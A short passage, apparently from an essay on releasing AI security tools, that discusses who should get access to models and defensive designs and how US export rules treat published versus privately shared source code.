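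Someone must also decide who gets access. Happe and Cito suggest that model providers control access to their models and screen requests for harmful content, but warn that this raises questions of fairness and policing. A bank could easily prove that it is a legitimate user of a security design, but a student or independent developer might not be able to, even though they may need a ready-made defence more.

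Private sharing can also create legal work that publication avoids. The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to published source code, meaning code that its author has let anyone obtain and pass on freely. Some encryption code must meet further conditions. Code that a builder shares only with chosen foreign partners doesn't qualify as published, so the builder has to check whether exporting it requires a licence. Ordinary defensive software often won't need one, but a small project may still find a public repository simpler. The exemption depends on how the author releases the code, so it can cover an attacking agent as well as a sandbox.
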